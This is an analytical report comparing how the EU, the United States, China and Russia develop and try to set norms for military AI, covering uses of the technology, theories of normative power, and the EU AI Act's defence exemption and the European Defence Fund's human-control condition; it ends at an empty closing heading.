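# Military AI and normative power: how the EU, the United States, China and Russia compete over AI for security use

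## What are the four powers competing for?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from ordering spare parts to choosing targets. The United States, China, Russia and the member states of the European Union are all putting it into service, and their intelligence agencies and cyber units use much of the same software outside combat. Each of the four wants forces that detect more, decide sooner and lose fewer people than a rival's. Each also wants to influence which uses of AI other countries accept as normal, an ability political scientists call normative power. The two aims can conflict, since a rule that wins a government respect abroad may forbid a weapon its generals want.

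"AI" covers many different military systems. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) go through the military uses one by one and conclude that an objection to one kind of system often does not hold for another. For example, a program that translates intercepted radio calls raises different problems from a drone that picks its own target.

### What armed forces use AI for

Intelligence analysis is the least dramatic use. Satellites, drones and listening posts collect far more material than analysts can look at, so software sorts it first. The US company Primer markets a system that takes intercepted Russian speech, filters out music and interference, translates the words into English and summarizes them in a few bullet points. Wood and colleagues point out that a poorly trained system may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious.

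Decision-support systems for targeting recommend what or whom to attack, and a person makes the formal decision. The best-known example is Israel's Lavender. According to Wood and colleagues, it combines phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranks people for possible attack. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Israeli intelligence analysts who talked to reporters. Israel says a human operator must approve every lethal action.

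An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate modern AI. Israel deployed the Harpy, a munition that seeks out radars and crashes into them, in the late 1980s, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. Machine learning lets weapons recognise objects by sight. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a "last mile" module that keeps a drone on course for its target after Russian jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. Such a drone is autonomous only when it loses that link, which is one reason governments find it so hard to agree on which weapons count as autonomous.

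In cyber operations, AI searches networks for weaknesses and writes the code to exploit them. Google said in 2026 that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack, though the hackers' language does not show that any government ordered the attack.

Governments disclose less about AI in nuclear warning and command than about any other use. AI could search satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch and give leaders a few more minutes to think. The standard cautionary example is from September 1983, when a much simpler computer system, used for Soviet satellite warning, reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five, and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

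### What it promises and what can go wrong

Officers mention speed more often than any other advantage. Many describe combat using US colonel John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. AI shortens the observing and orienting, and can rank the options for whoever decides.

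AI also lets a small staff do work that would otherwise be too large for any staff. Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company that has offered its services to Ukraine, claims to hold two billion images of faces from Russian social media. Lower cost matters more in a long war. SIPRI (2026), the peace research institute in Stockholm, says Russia turned to large numbers of cheaper weapons as its invasion of Ukraine became a war of attrition, with drones partly making up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles. Machines can also go where a soldier would probably die. Boeing is developing the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that a pilot in another aircraft would direct as a wingman.

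Many of the claims deserve some scepticism because they come from the firms that sell the systems. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, a large US supplier of military software, without checking it.

The most obvious danger is a misidentified target. The accuracy of image-recognition models can drop sharply when a scene differs from their training data, sometimes in ways a person would not notice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and then misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An army can test for this only in places where it expects to fight. The amount of training data can also mislead. The South Korean maker of the Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is less than ten hours of film at cinema frame rate.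 The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills teach a model more than consecutive frames do, but a buyer should still ask about it.

Over-reliance on machine advice is harder to see from outside. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what a computer suggests, and the way a screen presents a recommendation can strengthen it. Intelligence software and targeting software may make the same mistake about the same man, but an officer using the targeting software may also have handed over the judgement about whether that man should die. In that case, the officer's approval on file may mean very little.

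Escalation is the danger with the least evidence and the highest stakes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system patrolling a tense border. It keeps soldiers out of harm's way, but it might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire, or advise its commanders to. If the other side has a similar system, the two could exchange several rounds before anyone could call the other side. This is why the people who want an advantage in speed also worry about it, since a faster response leaves less time for someone like Petrov to object.

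### Which rules apply

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight, whoever started the war. It has three requirements that matter most for AI:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
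- **Precaution:** they must do what is feasible to verify targets and to spare civilians.

These duties do not mention AI, but they still apply when it is used. A commander who acts on an AI-generated risk score owes civilians the same care as one who acts on a scout's report. Proportionality is harder to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a judgement about a particular attack in particular circumstances. Such a weapon may strike hours after a person last made any judgement, and by then a family may have moved into the building.

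That problem explains the appeal of human control, the requirement that people keep real influence over the use of force. Its best-known wording, "meaningful human control", has no agreed legal definition, so governments can endorse the phrase while meaning different things by it. One may want an operator to approve every strike, while another may accept a commander setting the area, the time limit and the type of target and leaving the rest to the weapon.

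Simmons-Edler and colleagues think labels of this kind describe real systems badly, because the same munition may need a person's approval on one mission and act alone on the next. They would instead give extra scrutiny to any system that cannot work without machine learning and that contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person oversees it. Their test would cover Lavender, which a test of autonomy would exclude because a person approves the attack.

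A government that claims to act responsibly may have committed itself through a treaty, a voluntary pledge or a national policy, and these bind it to different degrees. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which the UN talks on autonomous weapons take place, has a 1995 protocol that bans blinding laser weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with weapons that use AI. A voluntary pledge, such as the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy of 2023, is easier to join, and a state can ignore it without breaking the law. A national policy instructs a government's own forces, who have to obey it. It can be far more detailed than any treaty, but the government can later change it without anyone else's agreement.

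Pledges and policies can still influence binding law. If enough states behave in a certain way and come to regard the behaviour as a legal duty, it can become customary law, which binds even states that never signed anything. This gives governments a practical motive to get other states to copy their standards.

### Unequal means

Unlike the other three powers, the European Union is a union of 27 states without an army of its own, and its members control their own forces and defence budgets. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) puts their combined spending at €418 billion in 2025, about $486 billion at the exchange rate the agency uses for US spending, and projects €454 billion for 2026. Taken together, the members are the second-largest military spender in the world, but they still buy and develop most equipment separately, and the agency believes this duplication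 seriously reduces what the money achieves.

The table below uses the agency's figure for the EU and SIPRI's for the other three powers. The counts of notable AI models come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a hand-picked list rather than a full census. The shares of computing power for the United States and China come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

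| | Armed forces (spending in 2025) | AI industry (notable models in 2025) | Access to advanced chips | Recent combat experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | $954 billion | 50 | 72% of AI computing power since 2022 | War on Iran in 2026 |
| **China** | About $336 billion | 30 | About 10%, including its own chips; subject to US controls | No major war since 1979 |
| **Russia** | About $190 billion | None listed | Under sanctions; imports components through third countries | Full-scale war in Ukraine since 2022 |
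| **European Union** | €418 billion, across 27 national forces | 1, from France | Small share of large AI computing clusters | None as a union; members arm and train Ukraine |

The spending column covers defence as a whole, so it does not rank the four powers on military AI. The Russian figure is especially uncertain. The European Defence Agency estimates €132 billion for the same year, or around €282 billion after adjusting for lower prices in Russia, and suspects the true total is higher than the official accounts suggest. SIPRI finds that about 79 per cent of Russia's national defence budget is now classified. China also publishes little. The US total fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine, so the drop does not mean American forces shrank.

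US AI companies attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion, The Next Web (2026) reported from the Stanford data, yet the best American models led the best Chinese models by less than three percentage points.

Advanced chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, give the United States its clearest leverage. The US company Nvidia supplies most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the leading designs. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that export licences would be refused with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, but not for stronger ones. Nvidia had nevertheless stopped shipping its licensed chips to China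 by November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then the United States had also added new limits on sales to data centres abroad, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

US export controls limit China's access to AI chips, but smugglers evade them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative supplier, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total AI computing power.

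Data-centre chips matter most for the large models that sift intelligence or find flaws in software. A drone's guidance module can run on a small commercial processor, which helps to explain how Russia, with almost no presence in the AI industry, can still field weapons such as the Lancet. The Lancet has been widely used in Ukraine and reportedly includes AI-based targeting. Russia also has an advantage over China in combat experience. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI systems may perform worse in combat than in exercises, and Russian engineers have been able to study where theirs fail in combat since 2022.

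## What is normative power, and how can it be recognised?

Analysts have no measure of normative power comparable to their estimates of defence budgets and chip shipments. Political scientists have disagreed for half a century about whether it is a separate kind of power, and most of that disagreement concerns Europe. The debate matters for military AI because a government that calls its weapons responsible is making a claim much like the EU's claims about human rights, and it invites the same doubts.

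### From civilian power to normative power

In 1972 François Duchêne, a European civil servant, described the European Community, which later became the EU, as a "civilian power" that was "long on economic power and relatively short on armed force". He saw this as an opportunity for the Community to help states deal with one another as people within a country do, through contracts, common institutions and a sense of shared responsibility. The idea seemed timely because American intervention in South-East Asia was failing, West Germany and Japan were gaining influence without military might, and tension between East and West had begun to ease.

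Duchêne never quite defined "civilian power". Smith (2005), in *Still 'civilian power EU?'*, later pieced together an ideal type from the literature. A civilian power has only non-military means, pursues goals such as international cooperation and the rule of law, relies on persuasion, and keeps its foreign policy under democratic control. No country fits perfectly, since even Europe's neutral states, which Smith thought came closest, have armies.

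Hedley Bull, a leading theorist of international relations, dismissed these ideas. In 1982, after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and the arms race had resumed, he wrote that Europe was "not an actor in international affairs" and did not seem likely to become one. He argued that its civilian influence depended on the military power of states. His seven-part remedy included a nuclear deterrent, stronger conventional forces and a bigger role for West Germany. With European defence budgets rising again, these proposals look less dated now than they did for most of the years since.

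Manners (2002), in *Normative Power Europe*, thought Duchêne had focused too much on economic resources and Bull too much on military forces, and that both cared mainly about relations between states. Yet the communist governments of eastern Europe had collapsed because their own leaders and citizens stopped believing in them, with no foreign army involved. Manners therefore proposed that the ability to shape conceptions of what is normal was a third kind of power, alongside civilian and military power, and called it "the greatest power of all".

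Manners argues that the EU has normative power more because of what it is than because of what it says or does. Its founders were reacting against the nationalism that had led to war and genocide. It combines national and supranational government, and its treaties commit it to stated principles. Manners finds five core norms in those treaties and related documents: peace, liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights. He adds four lesser, more contested norms: social solidarity, anti-discrimination, sustainable development and good governance. None of the nine deals directly with how armed forces should fight, so the theory alone is no reason to expect the EU to lead on military AI.

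Manners lists six factors that shape how the EU's norms spread:

- Contagion is imitation that the EU did not set out to cause. South America's trade bloc Mercosur, for example, followed the European example of regional integration.
- Informational diffusion works through declarations and new policy initiatives.
- Procedural diffusion works through a formal tie, such as a cooperation agreement or talks on joining the EU.
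- Transference happens when norms travel with trade, aid or technical help, and it can involve financial rewards and sanctions.
- Overt diffusion comes from physical presence, such as embassies or the monitors whom the EU sent to the former Yugoslavia.
- The cultural filter is the set of ideas and identities through which people abroad receive a norm, and which leads them to learn it, adapt it or reject it. Manners gives democratic norms in China and environmental norms in Britain as examples.

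Transference fits badly with the rest, because a government that changes a law to keep its aid may comply without accepting the norm. Manners later narrowed the idea of normative power in a chapter for Gerrits's *Normative Power Europe in a Changing World* (2009), describing its pure form as using argument, praise and shame, without payment or force. He wrote that it works like water on stone, though in practice it is usually mixed with other kinds of power. Lisbeth Aggestam replied in the same volume that this mixing changes the nature of persuasion, since criticism feels different when it comes from someone who can also withhold money.

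### The death penalty as a worked example

Manners tested his theory on the EU's campaign against the death penalty. Most governments had long treated executions as their own business. In 1983 the Council of Europe, a larger body separate from the EU, wrote abolition into a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU took up the cause rather late. Before 1990 only six of its 12 members had abolished the death penalty, and Britain, the last member to abolish it fully, did so in 1998.

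In June of that year the EU adopted guidelines that made abolishing the death penalty abroad an aim of its foreign policy. In December Austria, which held the rotating presidency, wrote to George W. Bush, then governor of Texas, about the condemned prisoner Stan Faulder. Between July 1999 and July 2000 the EU raised the issue with more than 20 governments. It put resolutions to the UN Commission on Human Rights in three successive years, and it worked with the Council of Europe on a €670,000 public information campaign in Albania, Turkey, Russia and Ukraine.

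Several countries did change, including Poland and Cyprus, which both ratified the protocol in 2000. Manners credits their talks on joining the EU, since both had belonged to the Council of Europe for years without ratifying. His own appendix weakens this claim, because it dates Poland's abolition of the death penalty to 1997, before the talks opened, and Cyprus's abolition for ordinary crimes to 1983. The talks may explain the ratifications but not the abolitions, unless Poland was acting in anticipation.

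Ukraine is a better example. In 1995 it promised the Council of Europe that it would halt executions, but it carried out 167 in 1996, more than any country except China. It abolished the death penalty in December 1999, after the EU had taken up the issue. Albania abolished it for ordinary crimes in 2000, under EU pressure that included a threat to EU support for legal reforms. The EU probably made a difference in both countries, but a threat of that kind is clearer evidence of leverage than of a change of mind.

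The evidence is weaker for other countries. Azerbaijan's parliament voted to abolish the death penalty in February 1998, four months before the EU adopted its guidelines, and Manners accepts that he cannot prove direct influence there. Turkey ended the penalty for civil offences in 2001, while it hoped to join the EU. Russia stopped executing people but kept the penalty in law. China executed at least 1,000 people in 2000 and the United States 85. Manners concedes that the EU was never going to persuade those two governments, but he counts it as an achievement that the death penalty became an international issue.

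Other factors also explain much of the move away from the death penalty. The Council of Europe made ratification a condition of its own membership in 1996. Romania, Hungary and Czechoslovakia abolished the death penalty as communism fell, years before the EU had a policy to promote. Amnesty International had campaigned since 1977, and the criminologist Roger Hood, whom Manners cites, names the human rights movement as the primary force behind abolition. In about a decade, 37 countries joined the abolitionist side, bringing it to 109 countries, against 86 that kept the penalty. The EU's campaign can account for only a few of the 37.

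The case is better evidence of motive than of influence. The EU gained nothing material from abolition and risked friction with important trading partners. In some member states, most of the public had not supported abolition even at home. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many EU leaders wanted to send terrorism suspects to the United States for trial, but the possibility of a death sentence there stood in the way. Because the EU's opposition to the death penalty obstructed something its own leaders wanted, it is difficult to dismiss as publicity.

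### What the critics say

Realists, who explain state behaviour mainly by power and security, doubt that norms have much effect. Adrian Hyde-Price argued in *'Normative' power Europe* (2006) that the Cold War's division into two blocs allowed European cooperation to begin, and that the American dominance that followed shaped its later development. On this view, member states use the EU as a joint tool for shaping their surroundings, with hard as well as soft power. Asle Toje made a similar argument in Gerrits's volume, updating Bull's objection by calling normative power "unknowingly parasitic" on traditional power.

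Realists are right about the security guarantee, but this does not prove that the norms merely conceal interests. As Storey and Durac (2009) argue in *'Normative or Realist' versus 'Normative and Realist'*, norms and interests are intertwined, and a government can sincerely believe in a rule that suits it. The useful evidence comes from cases where norms and interests diverge. Aggestam names energy and migration as areas where the EU already has to choose between them. She also cites Ole Elgström's study of EU agreements with developing countries, which found that European officials believed altruistic principles guided their policy, while outsiders saw self-interest and a "hidden agenda".

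In 2005, Thomas Diez criticised the label itself. He argued that the United States had acted as a normative power well before the EU, with Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points and the international institutions of the 1940s. He added that calling Europe normative helps Europeans build an identity at other people's expense, since it implies that others are less principled. Smith similarly complained that the word "civilian" often just means "good", which discourages hard questions about what the EU does.

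Manners (2006), in *The European Union as a Normative Power*, answered that the EU judges itself by external standards, such as the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He compared how many of 30 treaties on labour, human rights, the laws of war and the environment different countries had ratified. EU members had ratified the most, and the United States far fewer. This is a fair reply on the comparison with the United States, but it proves less about conduct. Manners admits this, noting that Cambodia ratified the Genocide Convention in 1950. He also describes his original article as a statement of what was good about the EU, which seems to concede Diez's point about flattery.

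Sjursen (2006) objects that writers describe the EU as a "force for good" without giving criteria by which a reader could reject the description. De Zutter (2010) addresses this by defining normative power so that calling a state a normative power does not imply praise. Under this definition, normative power requires neither universal norms nor any particular set of instruments, and it can be cosmopolitan, soft-imperialist or even despotic. This makes it possible to compare the EU with China and Russia.

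Other critics accept that the EU changes behaviour abroad but attribute this to its market. Chad Damro's *Market Power Europe* (2012) treats the EU as primarily a large regulated market that spreads its rules to others, deliberately or not. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the best-known version of the argument later that year in her article *The Brussels Effect*. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad that occurs when firms that want access to the EU market apply its rules everywhere. A software company with European users may give its customers in Brazil the same privacy settings because running two systems would cost more.

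According to Bradford, a regulator's rules spread abroad when its market is large and it is both able and willing to enforce strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and firms must find it impractical to make a separate version for other markets. Armies, unlike most consumers, can order software to their own specification from suppliers that sell nothing in Europe. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

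The market argument explains why companies follow EU rules, but it is weaker at explaining what governments come to believe. It explains little about the EU's influence on the death penalty, where the EU was not regulating a product. Still, complying with a rule sometimes leads people to believe in it. A foreign firm that already follows a strict rule has a reason to want its own government to impose the same rule on its competitors, and officials who administer a rule for years may come to think it obvious. Gerrits suggests that labour and environmental standards might serve the EU better than talk of universal values, which many people outside Europe dislike.

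### How a norm takes hold

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, gives the standard account of how norms spread. In the first of its three stages, a norm emerges because particular people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, push for it. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw the wounded left on the battlefield at Solferino in 1859 and went on to help found the Red Cross.

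Once enough states accept the norm, rarely fewer than about a third of them according to Finnemore and Sikkink, it reaches a tipping point and cascades. Governments then join with little pressure at home, because they want approval or fear looking bad beside their peers. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without debating it, mainly because of law, professional training and office routine. For an army, that would mean manuals, exercises and the checks a new weapon must pass.

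The ban on anti-personnel landmines fits the pattern well. About 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. It also mattered which states supported the ban. A promise from a country that had never made or used mines changed little, but Finnemore and Sikkink thought that support from Britain and France, both producers, might have helped to start the cascade. The United States, China and Russia did not join the treaty.

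Even an accepted norm can weaken. In 2025 the EU members Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Some norms also grow out of what armed forces habitually do, rather than starting with a campaign.

### Normative powers other than the EU

The EU is not the only power that claims to act on principle. *Who Is a Normative Foreign Policy Actor?* (Tocci, 2008) applies one framework to China, India, Russia, the United States and the EU, with specialists writing on each. The framework covers what a power wants, how it acts and what it achieves.

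Tocci classifies goals using a distinction from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers. A possession goal is something a state wants for itself, such as territory or a tariff preference. A milieu goal is a change in the conditions under which all states live, such as stronger international law. States often gain from milieu goals too, but a state with a real milieu goal keeps pursuing it when the immediate benefit disappears. Tocci also requires that the resulting rules bind everyone, including the state that proposed them. Normative means comply with domestic and international law. A result is normative if a researcher can trace a stronger system of international rules to what the power did or failed to do.

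Foreign policies fall into four types, depending on their goals and means. A normative policy has principled goals and lawful means, and a realpolitik policy has neither. A status quo policy follows the law without trying to develop it. In an imperial policy, an actor claims principled goals but exempts itself from the rules. This type is the most likely to be mistaken for a normative policy.

The book's 40 case studies do not support a simple ranking of the powers. The book classes the EU's eastward enlargement as normative, its policy towards Russia as realpolitik and its policy in Kosovo as imperial, and finds examples of every type for the other powers too. The preface concludes that "everyone is capable of everything." Nevertheless, the specialists, most of whom were citizens of the power they studied, tended to find that it leaned towards the normative. Outsiders would probably disagree.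 Tocci guesses, without survey evidence, that Serbs would call Russia normative and the EU imperial, and that Kosovars would call the EU normative.

Part of the disagreement is about which principles count as norms. Tocci places the United States at the end of a range that puts individual rights first, and China and Russia towards the end that puts state sovereignty first. A Chinese diplomat who opposes foreign interference may therefore be defending a principle with a firm basis in international law, even when the principle also protects the Chinese government.

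The contributors on the United States, China and Russia all objected to using international law as the standard, partly because powerful states had so much influence over its content. Daniel Hamilton, who wrote on the United States, added that "no nation on earth could pass this test with any consistency". Tocci and Manners accepted much of this criticism in the final chapter. They proposed judging powers by degree, and asking whether a power coerces others as well as whether it stays within the law.

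Kavalski (2013), in *The struggle for recognition of normative powers*, argues that normative powers are those that others recognise as such, so a government cannot qualify simply by declaring itself one. The evidence of recognition is how the states on the receiving end react. Recognition is a poor sole test, though, because a client state may praise its patron for reasons unrelated to norms.

*Worlding the Study of Normative Power* (Kavalski and Cho, 2018) also compares Europe with China, and describes two ideas of how something becomes normal. The European model rests on the *acquis communautaire*, the body of written law and obligations that EU members share. The Chinese model rests on *guanxi*, lasting relationships in which each side owes the other favours and consideration. *Guanxi* is mostly unwritten and depends on context, so a researcher who looks only for signed rules could miss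 it.

Kavalski and Cho's main example is the "16+1" group, through which China met central and eastern European countries, many of them inside the EU. They think China's ideas, as well as its money, attracted these governments. The money seems the safer explanation, and Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia had left the group by the end of 2022. In *From Partners to Rivals*, Yılmaz describes the EU's own attempts to transform China as fruitless. *The Functioning of Normative Power* (2024) studies the EU and China side by side and defines normative power as a strategy for getting others to follow or accept one's values, a definition that any state could meet.

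### Four tests

Four questions follow from this literature, and they apply equally to the EU, the United States, China and Russia. The first, which draws on Tocci's use of milieu goals and responds to the realist charge, is whether a power's aims are more than self-interested. A power meets this test if it pursues something that would also benefit others and continues to pursue it when its own advantage shrinks, even if it is not selfless.

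The question of whether the power works by persuasion comes from Manners's later work and Smith's ideal type. Smith uses K.J. Holsti's scale, which runs from persuasion through rewards and punishments to force. Most diplomacy falls in the middle. Tocci cautions that a weak state may agree with a strong one because it is afraid to refuse, and that a power that only persuades may have no other means. This caution applies to all four powers.

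The third test is whether others adopt the norm. It follows from Manners's definition, because a power that changes nobody's idea of what is normal has not exercised normative power. Finnemore and Sikkink describe what deeper adoption looks like, and Kavalski also considers how those on the receiving end react. The main risk is crediting a campaign with changes that had other causes, as the death penalty case shows.

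The last question is whether the power binds itself to rules even when they go against its interests. The principle that it should bind itself comes from Tocci, and the imperial type shows why this matters. Requiring that the rules go against its interests corrects a weakness in Manners's count of treaties, because a state can easily ratify a ban on something it never meant to do.

| Test | Evidence for a pass | Evidence for a fail |
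|---|---|---|
| Are its aims more than self-interested? | It supports limits on military AI that would protect other countries' civilians too, and keeps supporting them after it takes the lead | It wants limits only on weapons in which a rival is ahead |
| Does it work by persuasion? | Governments that could safely refuse agree, and give their own reasons | Agreement follows a threat, a payment or pressure over arms or trade |
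| Do others adopt the norm? | States outside its alliances change their laws, training or weapons purchases, and the change leads back to its efforts | Others only sign a statement, or had already made the change |
| Does it bind itself when that is costly? | It gives up a useful weapon or attack, or punishes its own forces for a breach | It exempts itself, or drops the rule in wartime |

A power can meet each test to a different degree. The Brussels effect, for example, would score highly on adoption but poorly on persuasion. A state that kept strict rules for its own drones and convinced nobody else would be restrained but would not have normative power.

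Secrecy makes the last test the hardest to apply to armed forces. Attacks that commanders call off seldom leave a public record, while attacks that kill civilians often do, so outsiders see more failures than restraint. They also see more of both in countries with a free press and independent courts. A lack of reported breaches in Russia or China is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

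## Does the EU shape military AI or only civilian AI?

Manners devised the concept of normative power with the EU in mind. The EU's AI Act, the world's first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, does not cover armed forces. The EU has one binding rule about human control of weapons, but it applies only to projects that receive money from a fairly small fund. European governments are paying for most of their rearmament in other ways.

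### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. It bans a few practices and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police. It places few or no duties on most other AI.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" and leaves member states' powers over national security untouched (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The exemption applies regardless of who uses the system, so it also covers a private contractor who analyses drone footage for an army.

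EU laws open with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that are not binding but help courts interpret the articles. *Recital 24* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exemption for national security on the ground that the EU treaties leave this subject to the member states alone. For defence, it adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating lethal force. The lack of a treaty on weapons that use AI weakens that argument.

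The member states also insisted on the exemption for a reason that had little to do with weapons. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* that governments could claim the national security exception only for what they do themselves. Once they oblige private companies to act for them, EU law applies. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes that governments responded in 2021 by trying to put a wider exception, which also covered private firms, into a draft law on electronic privacy. That law stalled, and they put almost the same words into the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou thinks the wording arguably contradicts the court's case law, which would take precedence, so a future judgment could narrow the exemption.

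According to *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), France led the coalition that won this and other concessions. The European Parliament had wanted a stricter law that banned most remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd.

### A drone that changes jobs

The AI Act does not apply to a reconnaissance drone whose software picks out people and vehicles in video, as long as the army that bought it uses it only for defence.

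The interior ministry then borrows the drone for two months to watch a land border at night. Even temporary use for law enforcement or public security brings a military system under the Act, and the border police, as the new user, must ensure it complies. The Act lists software that detects people for border control as high-risk, so the duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The police may find this difficult because a defence contractor holds the information about how the software was trained. The contractor had no reason to prepare it for a civilian regulator and may want to keep it secret. When the drone goes back to the army, the exemption applies again.

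The manufacturer would be responsible for complying with the Act if it had sold the drone to both armies and police forces from the start. The army's use of its own drones would still be exempt, as would its military use of a drone designed for the police.

The ministry might try to avoid all this by calling the border operation a matter of national security. Under the court's 2020 definition, a threat to national security must be present or foreseeable, and serious enough to endanger the state or society. A general risk of disorder does not count. Routine smuggling would probably not qualify, but a hostile neighbour deliberately sending people across the border might. Governments have no common definition, and civil society groups fear that some will stretch the term to cover ordinary border management. Until a case reaches the court, the European Commission and national authorities decide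 how strictly to read the exemption, and Vogiatzoglou expects countries to differ. Even if the national security claim is valid, EU data protection law may still apply to data that first came from private companies or the police.

The Act's high-risk duties for uses such as law enforcement were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, the legal news service Mondaq reported. Systems on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Even without such a change, public authorities must make them comply by 2 August 2030, according to Modulos, which sells compliance software. A drone that the border police take over in early 2027 could therefore fly for more than three years before it has to comply.

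### Rules that do reach defence

The European Defence Fund pays companies and research institutes in different countries to develop defence technology together. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) gives the Fund €9.45 billion for 2021 to 2027. The Fund may not support "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible for funding.

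*The European Defence Fund* (Turek 2024), a paper for the disarmament group Article 36, calls this the first binding law above the national level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The Commission's draft had mentioned the subject only in a recital. The Parliament added a binding rule against funding weapons that lack meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. In the final negotiations, negotiators added the words "the possibility for" and the reference to strikes against humans.

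Both changes narrow the rule. A weapon may now qualify for funding if an operator could intervene, even if nobody does on most missions. A munition that targets unmanned radars seems to fall outside the rule, and it is unclear whether the rule covers one that targets a crewed tank. But all 27 governments voted for the regulation, including some that have opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in UN talks. Turek argues that those governments can hardly keep calling the phrase unworkable after adopting it as a legal test.

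The Commission enforces the condition before it signs a funding agreement. Applicants first assess their own project and must state which functions will be autonomous and whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the system advises people, they must explain how those people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision. The Commission and independent experts then screen the answers and examine serious cases in more depth. They can write conditions into the agreement, and they must reject proposals they consider ethically unacceptable.

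The EU enforces the human-control condition through its funding, but it has little control over the finished weapon. It does not own the products of development projects, and the regulation leaves exports to the member states. A government could also pay to add more autonomy to a funded drone itself. In 2024 Turek recommended that Fund officials explain to other governments how they apply the condition in practice. Without such detail, outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a proposed weapon.

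The Parliament has gone further in its resolutions. In 2018 it called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons that strike without meaningful human control, and for a common EU position on them. In 2022 it called for talks on a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. These resolutions are not binding, and the Parliament had more effect on the Defence Fund, where it was one of the two lawmakers and could insist on an amendment.

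The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), the most detailed European document on the subject, is a white paper with no legal force. A working group of defence ministries, universities and companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA produced it. The member states' defence ministries approved it, although its introduction describes the approach as "food for thought". It lists more than 30 properties of a trustworthy system, among them accuracy, robustness and traceability. Buyers are meant to link each risk to one or more of these properties, choose a way to measure them, and check the results before they settle the design and again when they test the product.

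For an engineer, the white paper is probably more useful than a resolution. It recognises that an enemy will try to deceive a military system, whereas a civil airliner flies in conditions that regulators can mostly set in advance, and it therefore recommends more monitoring while the military system is running. But it treats meaningful human control as one part of "controllability", and it sets a low standard by defining this as a property that lets "a human or another external agent" intervene. It also offers little to the border police with their borrowed drone, because its section on systems that must satisfy both civilian and military rules is only five short bullet points, one of which is the question of how to enable the use of AI in peacetime.

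| | Legal force | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act's military exemption** | Binding law | The Commission and national authorities police its limits; the Court of Justice has the last word | In force; high-risk duties for systems that move to police or border work start in December 2027 |
| **Defence Fund's human-control condition** | Binding on projects that receive the Fund's money | The Commission, with independent experts | In force; the Fund ends in 2027 |
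| **Parliament's resolutions** | None | Nobody | No treaty has followed |
| **Defence Agency's white paper** | None | Nobody | Available to ministries and industry as guidance |

### Rearmament and simpler rules

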